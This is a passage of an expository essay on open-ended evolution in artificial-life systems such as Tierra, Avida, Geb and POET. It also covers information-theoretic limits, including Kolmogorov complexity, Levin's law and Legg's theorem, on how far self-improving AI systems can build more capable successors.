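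The comparison is not quite fair. Nobody can run a neutral shadow of life on Earth, so the researchers assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity, as the researchers acknowledge. A more basic problem is that Echo's fixed supply of resources limits the number of agents, and therefore the number of genotypes. Earth has a ceiling too, if only because it has a finite number of molecules. The data show that Echo reached its ceiling and that life had not clearly reached one, but they don't show that life has no ceiling.

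### Two ways to pass the test

In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley argued that a model should be compared with life only during its growth phase, before it fills the available space. He then built a series of simple models to see how little it takes to reach class 3.

In Maley's third model, parasites spread across a grid of 65,536 cells, each containing a host with a fixed 32-bit string. A parasite's fitness is the number of bits in its string that match the host's, and a new parasite can displace a neighbour that is no fitter. The simulation stops when half the grid is full. Diversity and mean activity grew without levelling off, and new activity rose. In the fourth model, the hosts evolve to escape the parasites, and the statistics had the same pattern as the fossil record. Maley still thought nobody would accept the third model as open-ended, because its niches were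 fixed from outside and nothing it produced could surprise anyone.

Alastair Channon rejects these passes, which depend on Maley's amended rule. The third model had less new activity than its shadow, although Maley expected it to overtake the shadow later. The fourth had less mean activity than its shadow.

Channon's own system, Geb, is harder to dismiss. Channon first reported in 2001 that Geb had passed the test, and gave a full account in 2006. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb's world as a grid of 20 by 20 squares with at most 400 agents. Each agent's genes specify how a small neural network grows. The network receives signals from the networks of nearby agents and controls when the agent turns, moves, mates or kills. Geb has no fitness formula, so all selection comes from what the agents do to each other.

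The components in this test were, roughly, the genes that helped build the networks. A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. New genes kept becoming established, and mean activity grew much faster than in the shadow. Diversity could not grow without limit in such a small population, so Geb reached class 3 through growth in mean activity. Bedau, Snyder and Packard had mentioned this possibility in a footnote but never observed it.

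Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. First, a single component that never dies makes the mean grow forever, as P does in the table above. Second, the shadow drifts away from the real run over millions of steps and stops being a good control. He therefore reset the shadow to match the real run every thousand steps. A component gained a point if it survived that interval only in the real run, and lost one if it survived only in the shadow. He also used the median, which a single long-lived component cannot distort. Geb passed again in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the agents either nearly died out or stopped reproducing.

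### Open-ended software or a weak test?

There is a reasonable case that Geb is open-ended. It passed a stricter version of the original test, and Stout and Spector tried and failed to get "unlifelike" systems past that version. Some of Geb's early adaptations are also easy to recognise. The first dominant agents spin in circles while killing and mating, and their signals keep one another active. Later "rebels" use those same signals to turn towards the spinners and attack them. Each successful strategy changes the environment for the other agents, which could plausibly keep evolution going.

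However, Channon could not work out what most of the later agents were doing. The statistics show that selection preserved their genes, but not that the agents could do anything new. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that even the median can mislead. If selection preserves just over half of the components unchanged, median activity grows forever, even if the rest of the population is doing nothing unusual. They think it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being open-ended in any interesting sense, and prefer to treat open-endedness as a matter of degree.

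A later experiment supports the more sceptical reading. *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) measured an agent's complexity by the number of different genes active in its neural development. When Channon enlarged only the world, or only the maximum size of the networks, the agents' maximum complexity levelled off. When he enlarged both, it kept rising, but only logarithmically, so each doubling of the limits added about the same amount. Geb is good evidence that selection in software can keep favouring new genes for millions of steps, but poor evidence that the agents keep becoming more capable, which a chain of better AI successors would require.

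Activity statistics also register only the kinds of component that someone chose in advance. If single cells joined to form animals, a count of genes would record some of the consequences but not the new kind of individual. Complexity has to be measured separately, as researchers have done in the artificial world Tierra. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) reports that a workshop in York found several kinds of open-endedness and no single test for them. Researchers are still proposing new measures, such as the score in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025), which is zero when a system settles into one repeating pattern and grows with the number and persistence of different patterns.

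### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness without any reference to evolution. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or research papers, and learns to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

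- **Novelty:** for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is an even later $T'$ with $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$.
- **Learnability:** whenever $t < t' < T$, $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$.

For example, a student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder. But reading the earlier papers makes the later ones less surprising.

The definition also allows for a time limit. AdA, for example, is an agent that trains on a huge variety of simulated tasks. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended with a horizon of about one month, because its new abilities started to plateau after that.

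### Improvement that keeps requiring information

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a stream of behaviour can be novel and learnable without any improvement in performance. Their definition applies to an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, in an environment with unknown properties $\theta$. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that an action must carry to earn at least $\rho$ on average:

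$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar{r}_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $\bar{r}_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for action $A$. Suppose an engineer earns one point for picking the strongest of the eight alloys in the earlier example and nothing otherwise. The engineer can average 1/8 of a point by guessing, which requires no information. Picking correctly every time requires 3 bits, and further information about the alloys cannot raise the score.

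An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose average bit-equivalent over all steps so far grows in proportion to time. Zhu and Van Roy prove that no environment with a finite number of actions $n$ is open-ended, because choosing an action never takes more than $\log_2 n$ bits. An agent might still learn an unlimited amount in such an environment, such as every decimal place of an alloy's strength, but the extra digits would not improve its choice.

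Their example of an open-ended environment is equivalent to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about one in six is worth turning on. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches can never use more than 100 bits. An agent that gradually considers more switches can keep finding good ones and raising its score. The environment remains open-ended even if a formula compresses the score into the range between 0 and 1. An agent can therefore need new information forever while its performance gains shrink towards zero.

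### Comparing the definitions on three cases

| System | Activity statistics | Hughes and colleagues | Zhu and Van Roy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | No | No | No |
| Chess program that trains against itself | Depends on what counts as a component | For people, possibly for a time; for a perfect player, no | No |
| Human science | Probably, but without a shadow run | Yes, while people can follow it | Unknown |

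A random-number generator fails all three tests. None of its numbers persists because it is useful, so a shadow run would look the same. An observer soon learns that all digits are equally likely, and after that the digits get no harder to predict. A generator that occasionally switched to a new, unrelated distribution could stay surprising, but studying its past would not help the observer predict it. Information about earlier digits also has no value to someone betting on the next one.

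The chess program is a harder case. If its components are its opening moves, good openings persist and mean activity keeps growing. The program could reach class 3, as Geb does, for as long as it keeps finding better openings. When it stops finding them, new activity falls to zero. Dolson and colleagues put such systems in a separate class, which Skusa and Bedau named "uncreative".

AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go partly by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues consider it open-ended for human observers because people could learn from its moves, yet it kept finding strategies that beat them. In Go, as in chess, an observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in such a system's moves, and an average player would eventually stop being able to learn from them.

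Under Zhu and Van Roy's definition, chess is not open-ended, because it has finitely many positions and therefore finitely many strategies. This limit hardly matters in practice, since specifying a complete strategy could take more than $10^{40}$ bits. Memory is a much tighter limit, because an agent with $N$ bits of memory can never use more than $N$ bits of information about its environment. No agent of fixed size can therefore achieve open-ended learning in this sense. The rules of chess also determine the best strategy from the start, so self-play produces the results of computation rather than new facts about the world. Such results are better handled by other measures, such as epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

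Human science has produced lasting innovations for centuries, and Packard and colleagues describe the stream of patents as open-ended. One study of patents used a learning algorithm to identify new clusters of technology as they formed, so the researchers didn't have to choose all the components in advance. But nobody can rerun history with randomly selected theories for comparison, and an error that stays in the textbooks gains activity every year, as a true theory does. Science meets the conditions of novelty and learnability for as long as people can understand it, but an increasingly elaborate fantasy saga could meet them too.

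Zhu and Van Roy's approach has the advantage of distinguishing science from the saga by its usefulness. But their definition so far covers only settings in which actions do not change the environment, and scientists change theirs by building instruments that make new experiments possible. Improving medicines and engines has kept requiring new facts about the world, but that does not prove it always will.

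## Why artificial worlds stop producing new complexity

Researchers define open-ended evolution in different ways, but few think an artificial world has clearly achieved it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) says that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau, after which they keep running but their complexity stops rising. Whether this implies that AI systems that build other AI systems will stall too depends on why the artificial worlds stall.

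### Tierra and its parasites

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described a simulated computer called Tierra. Its memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions, each one of 32 kinds. Ray wrote one 80-instruction program, the "ancestor", which only copies itself. It finds its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a free block of memory that size. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and releases the copy as an independent program.

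The programs compete for processor time and memory. A routine called the slicer gives each program a short turn on the processor. Once the soup is about 80% full, another routine, the reaper, kills the program at the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and programs that make errors move forward, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. Mutations come from copying errors and random changes to the soup. Tierra has no scoring formula, so a program succeeds by leaving more descendants than its neighbours.

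A program in Tierra cannot overwrite its neighbours, but it can read and run their code, which makes parasites possible. The ancestor marks its parts with short patterns of instructions. A single mutation can turn the pattern that marks the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring without a copying routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but they can run the copying routine of a nearby host. They have only 45 instructions to copy, so they spread faster than their hosts until hosts become scarce.

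Other programs then evolved in response. Some hosts, 79 instructions long, resisted the parasites, but then a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could get around their resistance. "Hyper-parasites" captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites extinct, then gave way to programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between those neighbours and exploited their cooperation. Ray had not planned any of this, and he described it as open-ended evolution.

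The longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, were less eventful. Ray gave longer programs proportionally more processor time, so length neither helped nor hurt them. The dominant programs stayed near the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs 400 to 800 instructions long took over, and most communities stayed in that range. The usual verdict on Tierra, as Gregor and Besse put it in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021), is that the process "eventually peters out".

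### Longer programs that were no more complex

A program can grow longer by collecting instructions that do nothing, so in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Russell Standish measured how much of each program mattered. He used a run of six billion instructions, in which program length rose from 80 to 526 instructions.

His measure depends on how many different programs behave in the same way. In slightly simplified form, the complexity of a program with $\ell$ instructions is

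$$C = \ell - \log_{32} W,$$

where $W$ is the number of programs of that length with the same behaviour. Suppose that 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything at all. Then $W = 32^{20}$, and the complexity is 80 − 20 = 60 instructions. Random filler would raise the program's Kolmogorov complexity, but it adds nothing to this measure.

Standish tested the programs from a long run against each other in pairs. He counted two programs as the same kind if they interacted in the same way with all the others, and found 26 kinds.

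$W$ is far too large to count directly, so as a shortcut Standish also replaced one instruction at a time and checked whether the program's behaviour changed. A site is "hot" if no replacement changes the behaviour and "cold" if at least one does. The number of cold sites is a rough estimate of complexity. A finer version gives site $i$ a value of $1 - \log_{32} n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of instructions, out of 32, that preserve the behaviour at that site. The site counts as 1 if only the existing instruction preserves the behaviour, 0.8 if two instructions do, and 0 if all 32 do.

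This shortcut misses redundant code. If a program contains two copies of a routine and needs only one, changing either copy alone makes no difference, so the shortcut counts every site in both copies as hot. Standish therefore also estimated the effect of combined changes. This took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors, compared with about three hours for the shortcut. Including combined changes raised the estimate for any one program by at most 58%.

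| Program length | First appeared after (million instructions) | Cold sites | Fuller estimate of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (ancestor) | 0 | 62 | 70.0 |
| 150 | 55 | 53 | 62.9 |
| 236 | 359 | 48 | 63.8 |
| 260 | 3,310 | 29 | 35.9 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 28 | 34.3 |

None of the 26 kinds scored higher than the ancestor on the fuller estimate. The program with 397 instructions was five times as long as the ancestor but only half as complex.

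Standish cautions that the run was not especially long and that complexity may take much longer to build up in the idle parts of a program. His measure also covers only individual programs, so it could miss growing complexity in the community as a whole. More importantly, nothing in Tierra favours complexity itself. A program that can use its neighbour's copying routine may do better without its own. The result shows that competition to reproduce does not necessarily make programs more complex, but it does not show that evolution in software never can.

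### Stepping stones in Avida

Avida is a similar world, but its programs can earn extra processor time by performing logical operations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) uses Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. It focuses on EQU, an operation that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree.

EQU is hard because Avida has only one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program has to execute NAND at least five times, with the right inputs, to perform EQU. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but not perform any logical operation.

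The researchers rewarded nine operations. The two easiest each doubled a program's supply of processor time, and harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16. EQU multiplied it by 32. They then ran the experiment again with some of the simpler rewards removed:

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
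| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations earned rewards. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible programs of the ancestor's length, and without rewards for the simpler operations, selection did not preserve the pieces from which EQU could be built.

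In one population that the researchers traced step by step, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The simpler functions were steps toward EQU, but there were many possible routes and no particular function was essential, since each was missing from at least one program whose offspring evolved EQU.

Some of the steps were harmful when they occurred. In the same population, one mutation destroyed the ability to perform the NAND function and cut the program's expected reproduction rate by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. They found the same dependence on a harmful mutation in three of the 23 successful populations. A process that immediately discarded every harmful mutation would have missed those routes to EQU.

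One could object that the researchers made EQU easy to reach by rewarding the steps towards it. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, since complex organs evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good reply about biology, but the rewards in Avida came from people who already knew which simpler functions could lead to EQU, and nobody knows the equivalent steps for abilities that do not yet exist.

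### Why do the gains stop?

Standish reports the common view that programs in Tierra and Avida quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. The best evidence is that complexity rose when Avida's designers added tasks to the environment. The 2003 experiment also rewarded only nine operations. The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed all nine got $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times the basic supply of processor time. After that, it could improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

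The fixed set of rewards explains this ceiling equally well. A program in Avida could evolve a tenth operation but would gain nothing from it. Gregor and Besse argue that any fixed objective tends to reduce a population to a few top-scoring solutions. In nature, by contrast, organisms create opportunities for one another, for example when one bacterium's waste becomes another's food. They do not test this argument against the alternatives. A fixed objective cannot be the whole explanation, because Tierra has no scoring formula and also levelled off.

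A third explanation is that the worlds lack the right kind of interaction between species. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) tested this in a version of Avida where a program needed to perform only one logical operation to obtain resources, and harder operations earned no more than easy ones. Parasites could infect a host only if both performed the same operation, and then took 80% of its processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

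The parasites had this effect because they could still attack earlier kinds of host. Many could perform four or five operations, so a host could not escape by returning to an old operation and usually had to evolve a harder one. Zaman and colleagues also ran experiments with parasites that could not evolve in response to the hosts. Some used a fixed mix of parasites from the halfway point of an original run, and others replayed the changes in that run's parasite population. The hosts became more complex than they would have without parasites, but less complex than when the parasites could respond to them. This is strong evidence that interaction drives complexity. But it did not raise the limit on complexity, since EQU was still the hardest operation available, and Tierra stopped producing new complexity even though it had parasites.

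The way a world encodes its organisms can also limit them. Ray noted that almost any mutation breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so he designed Tierra's language to tolerate changes better. Even so, two of his communities died out after their dominant programs grew to 700 to 1,400 instructions. At Ray's usual rate of one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, programs of that length would pick up about 0.3 to 1.4 errors per copy. Ray suspected that hardly any program could still produce accurate offspring. Longer programs need more reliable copying, but Tierra's programs could not change the error rate Ray had set.

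A richer encoding does not guarantee interesting results. Packard and colleagues illustrate this with two systems. In Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry, the fitness formula can score single entities and groups of any size, so the number of possibilities grows enormously as groups form. Hintze, by contrast, built a very simple system that produces new entities forever, but they are all statistically very similar.

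The last explanation is a lack of computing time. Ray's programs stayed near their original length for up to 1.44 billion instructions before they suddenly grew, so a shorter run would have shown a plateau. Michel and colleagues found that size also matters in Flow-Lenia, a simulated world in which patches of matter move around and carry their own rules of behaviour. When they reran selected worlds at larger scales, coherent structures appeared that were bigger than the entire original grid. But complexity in Channon's Geb grew logarithmically, which suggests that more computing power may bring only slow progress.

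These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different worlds. The evidence is strongest for rewarded stepping stones and for interaction because it comes from controlled experiments. But both sets of experiments explain how populations reached EQU, not how evolution could continue indefinitely.

### Evolving the problems as well as the solutions

If a fixed environment causes the plateau, an obvious remedy is to let the environment evolve too. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that does this with a simulated two-legged walker and a population of obstacle courses. POET starts with flat ground and repeats three steps:

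1. It randomly changes existing courses and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, with a preference for unusual courses.
2. It trains a small neural network to control the walker on each course.
3. It tries out walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another one does better.

The researchers then took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and used the same training method on each one from scratch. A score of 230 counts as a solution, but the best score in five attempts was below 40 on every course. Since a fall loses 100 points, the walkers learned to move forward and then stand still in front of the first serious obstacle. Gradually increasing the difficulty often worked for the easier courses, but not for the hardest ones.

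Swapping walkers between courses helped because training on a harder course could lead to a better solution on an easier one. For example, one walker learned to shuffle along flat ground in a crouch and then stopped improving. POET copied it to a new course with stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved the standing walker back to flat ground, further training raised its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

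POET can therefore produce stepping stones that nobody planned, but only within narrow limits. Its courses vary in five features, including gap width and stump height, and each feature has a maximum value. POET can invent harder courses but not a different task. The three main runs each lasted about ten days on 256 processor cores, too short to show whether progress would have continued up to those limits.

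*TerraLingua* (2026) criticises POET for still pursuing a fixed objective, completing the course. It instead puts language models in a simulated world where they can write whatever they like. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid and must find food to survive. They can send messages, share or steal energy, and reproduce. They can also leave texts, called artifacts, that others can read and edit after the author has died. The researchers tested eight versions of this world, with five runs each.

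The agents wrote survival guides, rules for sharing energy and political manifestos. In the main version, the longest chains of texts that built on earlier texts averaged 175 steps. When agents could not see existing texts, the chains stayed shallow, though this is partly true by construction, since an agent cannot build on a text it has never seen. Agents instructed to be creative wrote more texts but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after an average of 108 time steps.

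Another language model scored each text for novelty from 0 to 5. Most texts scored 0, and in the main version only about 0.4% scored above 3. The model compared each text only with earlier ones in the same run, and it gave a 5 to the first note in one run, "Hello, I'm alive!", so even the high scores should be treated with some caution.

*TerraLingua* concludes that its world supports open-ended cultural evolution. Its results show that language models can accumulate and revise shared texts without a set goal. They provide much less evidence about plateaus, because no run lasted more than 3,000 time steps and a long chain of revisions may include no improvements. The agents' weights also stayed fixed, so any lasting gain had to come from the texts.

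### Bacteria that keep getting fitter

A much longer experiment uses living organisms. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida study, started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. They live in flasks with limited glucose. The researchers freeze samples at regular intervals so they can measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestor.

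In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to data from the first 50,000 generations. Both curves describe gains that become smaller over time. One approaches a ceiling, while the other is a power law with no ceiling:

$$w(t) = (1 + bt)^a$$

Here $w(t)$ is fitness relative to the ancestor after $t$ generations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The power law fitted the data better. It also predicted later fitness more accurately when the researchers fitted both curves to the early generations alone.

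The fitted curve has no ceiling, but it rises slowly. The fitted value of $a$ is about 0.1, so after a while, doubling the number of generations raises fitness by only about 7%. If the curve held for 2.5 billion generations, the bacteria would be about 4.7 times as fit as their ancestor. A good fit over 50,000 generations also doesn't prove that the curve holds forever, since bacteria cannot divide infinitely fast. Still, the experiment shows that a population can keep improving for a very long time in a simple environment that hardly changes.

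The bacteria also evolved something new. In *Evolution of Novelty*, a page from the long-term evolution experiment, Lenski writes that he chose the simplest environment he could, which should have left little opportunity for new functions to evolve. But the flasks contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it. Lenski's student Zachary Blount searched 10 trillion cells of the original ancestor for a mutant that could do the same and found none. As with EQU, the new ability seems to have depended on earlier mutations. Even a very long plateau in one measure is therefore weak evidence that nothing new can evolve.

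### Does the same thing happen to AI systems?

Artificial worlds generally reach plateaus in complexity. The argument from artificial life to AI is that AI systems building successors resemble these worlds in the relevant way and so will plateau too. But complexity is different from capability, and Tierra never selected for programs that could do more. Avida is a better comparison because it rewarded specific abilities, and AI developers also select for capability.

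The second step is weaker, because mutation in these worlds is blind. Fifty Avida populations rewarded only for performing the logic function EQU never evolved it, though they tested about a billion programs in total. The researchers understood logic, so they could write a program that performs EQU themselves. An AI system that understands code can also skip many of the steps that blind evolution needs. It can combine ideas from distant fields and predict that a change will fail before anyone tests it.

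Understanding helps less when nobody knows the solution. An AI system that tries to invent a better training method may have no way to tell whether a half-finished idea is promising, like a population that gets no reward until it performs EQU. The experiments with POET show that even a guided search can fail. The training method estimated which changes to the network would raise the score and moved in that direction, but it still got stuck in front of the obstacles because the first steps towards jumping over them lowered the score.

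The analogy is also weak because artificial worlds are small. Tierra's programs run in a memory of 60,000 instructions and can adapt only to that world. An AI laboratory can collect data, run physical experiments and take on new problems, so it is much less likely to run out of new things to learn. The comparison fits a closed loop better, such as a model that can only rewrite its own scaffold and test itself on a fixed set of puzzles. Programs in Tierra also cannot change their instruction set or the rate of copying errors, whereas an AI system with enough access could redesign the equivalent parts of its successor.

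Among the reasons artificial worlds plateau, a fixed reward applies most directly to AI systems that build successors. Once several candidate successors get full marks on a test, choosing among them by that test is no better than choosing at random. Self-improving coding agents also plateau, though a fixed test is only one possible reason. A laboratory can write harder tests, but it has to know which abilities to test for.

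Selecting for a fixed reward can also discard changes that lead to new abilities. In 20 of the 23 Avida populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it would have been harmful overall if EQU had earned no reward, because of the damage it did elsewhere. An AI system that judges its successors with an incomplete test could likewise reject a successor with a valuable new ability because it scores slightly worse on everything the test measures.

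## How much information a closed system can add

Tierra and Avida stopped producing new complexity, but no experiment can show that they had to stop. Mathematicians have proved limits on how much information a program's successors can contain if the program receives nothing from outside. These limits hold however long the program runs, but they constrain what the successors can do much less than one might expect.

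### A million generations add about 20 bits

Consider a program $P_1$ that receives no input and uses no random numbers. It prints another program, $P_2$, which prints $P_3$, and so on. Anyone who has $P_1$ can describe the $n$th program without writing it out: run $P_1$, run whatever it prints, and stop at program number $n$. This description consists of $P_1$, the number $n$ and a few fixed instructions for the loop. Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, is the length of the shortest description, so

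$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + c.$$

The term $\log_2 n$ is roughly the number of binary digits in $n$. The next term is the number of extra bits needed to mark where $n$ ends, so that a computer can separate it from the rest of the description. The constant $c$ accounts for the bits that describe the loop and does not depend on $n$.

For the millionth program, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, and the end marker adds about 9 more. A million generations therefore add less than 30 bits plus the constant, and a trillion add about 51 plus the constant. The millionth program may still be enormous when written out in full, but very short instructions are enough to produce it from the first one.

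Strictly speaking, a machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, although some people conclude that it can't, and Yampolskiy's list of obstacles includes that claim. In *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, McCabe (2008) quotes and accepts a counterexample that Peter de Blanc gave on a mailing list. Each machine builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. The copies are all different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so eventually some copy must be more complex than its maker. But each step can add only a small constant, and the total gain stays small because every later machine follows from the same starting point.

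The computer scientist Matt Mahoney applied this reasoning to programs that pursue a goal. In his definition, as Yampolskiy reports it, a goal assigns a score to every possible output, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it gets more time. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and its score eventually stays higher. Mahoney calls a program recursively self-improving if it starts an endless series of programs, each of which prints an improved successor. He proved that the complexity of the $n$th program grows no faster than $\log n$.

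Such programs exist. Mahoney announced one in September 2008 in *A model of RSI*, a message to the same mailing list, and called it "rather trivial". For example, suppose the goal is to print large numbers, and version $i$ prints $i$ times the number of seconds it has run. If each version replaces $i$ with $i+1$ in its successor, the series improves forever, though only a counter changes. Mahoney's definition doesn't require the programs to get better at improving, so the example is little evidence about an intelligence explosion. The $\log n$ result also treats the size of the first program as a constant. If that program is an AI system whose shortest description is a trillion bits long, the constant accounts for nearly all the information in its successors.

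### Random numbers do not bring in facts

The bound does not hold if the program can use random bits. If each generation adds one random bit to its successor, complexity rises by about a million bits over a million generations. Two other theorems cover this case, because they limit how much information a system has about something else.

Information theorists call the first one the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be some facts about the world, $Y$ the memory of the present system and $Z$ its successor. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

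$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The system may compute $Z$ in any way it likes and may use random numbers, provided that these are independent of $X$. Take the eight alloys again, and suppose that a sealed program holds a correct report that the strongest is among the first four. It has 1 of the 3 bits it needs, and no rewriting of its code will give a successor 2 bits on average. The successor could still name one of the four alloys at random and be right a quarter of the time. The inequality allows for such luck because it concerns averages.

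Leonid Levin proved a similar result for single objects in the 1970s. Define the algorithmic information that two objects share as the number of bits saved by describing them together:

$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y).$$

Levin's non-growth law states that for any computer program $f$,

$$I(f(x):y) \le I(x:y) + K(f) + c.$$

The length of $f$ has to appear on the right because someone could have written $y$ into $f$. If the program also tosses coins that are independent of $y$, it can gain information about $y$ by luck, but the probability of gaining more than $m$ bits is at most about $2^{-m}$. For 20 bits, that is about one in a million, up to a constant factor. Neither result depends on running time, so a closed system cannot get around them however long it runs.

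However, ignoring running time also makes both results poor guides to what a system can do. A very short program can generate the first million digits of pi, so no object can share much algorithmic information with them. By Levin's measure, a computer that spends an hour calculating the digits gains practically nothing.

### Complexity is a poor measure of capability

A more complex program can be less capable. The blog post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* answers a Twitter user who had argued from Kolmogorov complexity that recursive self-improvement is impossible. It points out that a bad predictor can be extremely complex, because a full description of it has to include all the particular ways it goes wrong. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines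 between them. The other, which is shorter and more accurate, calculates a parabola from the starting position, the velocity and the Moon's gravity.

A short program can also be extremely capable if it has enough time. A perfect chess strategy written out in full would be astronomically long, but a program of a few pages could produce one by searching every possible game. The strategy therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, though no computer will ever finish the search. A sealed system that found a fast way to play almost as well would have added little or no algorithmic information. Measures that account for computing time, such as epiplexity, can register this gain.

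Copying is an even simpler case. McCabe observes that a billion personal computers have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity as one but are far more useful. An AI system that makes a million copies of itself and gets them to work together has likewise added only a few bits of information.

A closed system still cannot learn facts that it cannot deduce. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, the system cannot learn it by building a more intelligent successor. Most proposals for self-improving AI do not assume otherwise.

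### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

The strongest link between complexity and capability comes from a theorem about prediction. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. The sequence must be computable, meaning some program generates it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one. The predictor may use unlimited data, time and memory.

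Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have complexity of at least about $n$:

1. Take any predictor $p$. Build a sequence by asking $p$ for its guess at each step and writing down the opposite digit.
2. By construction, $p$ is wrong at every step and never learns this sequence.
3. A program that generates the sequence needs only $p$ and an instruction to flip its output. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most $K(p) + c$.
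4. If $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, this one must have a complexity above $n$. So $K(p) + c > n$.

For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit gets every digit of the simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … wrong. Making the predictor random does not help much, because the program that builds the sequence can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess. The bound is nearly exact, since Legg shows that a predictor of complexity about $n + 2\log_2 n$ is enough.

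Together with the $\log n$ bound, this limits what a sealed program's successors can learn. If the first program's shortest description is a billion bits long, then, ignoring small constants, none of its first million successors can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to, say, 1.01 billion bits.

Although a simple predictor cannot learn every complex sequence, it can learn many that are far more complex than itself. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated its beginning. A slightly more complex predictor can learn any repeating pattern, even if the pattern is a trillion random digits long.

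Legg also shows that sequences that only a complex predictor can learn take an enormous amount of computation to generate. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th digit some program produces within $2^n$ steps, at least from some point on. For the 300th digit, that allows about $10^{90}$ steps. Any sequence that a physical computer could generate to a useful length falls well within this limit, so the predictor could in principle learn it. But the predictor runs every program up to a certain length for an exponentially growing number of steps, so it is useless in practice.

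So the theorem puts almost no limit on which practically computable patterns a sealed system's successors could eventually learn. How quickly they learn and how little data they need matter far more. Legg's argument applies in a modified form to predictors with limited time, because flipping a predictor's output takes almost no computation. For every fast predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong and that takes about as much computation to generate as the predictor takes to run. Therefore no successor can be the best at everything, but it can still be much better than its maker at the tasks that matter.

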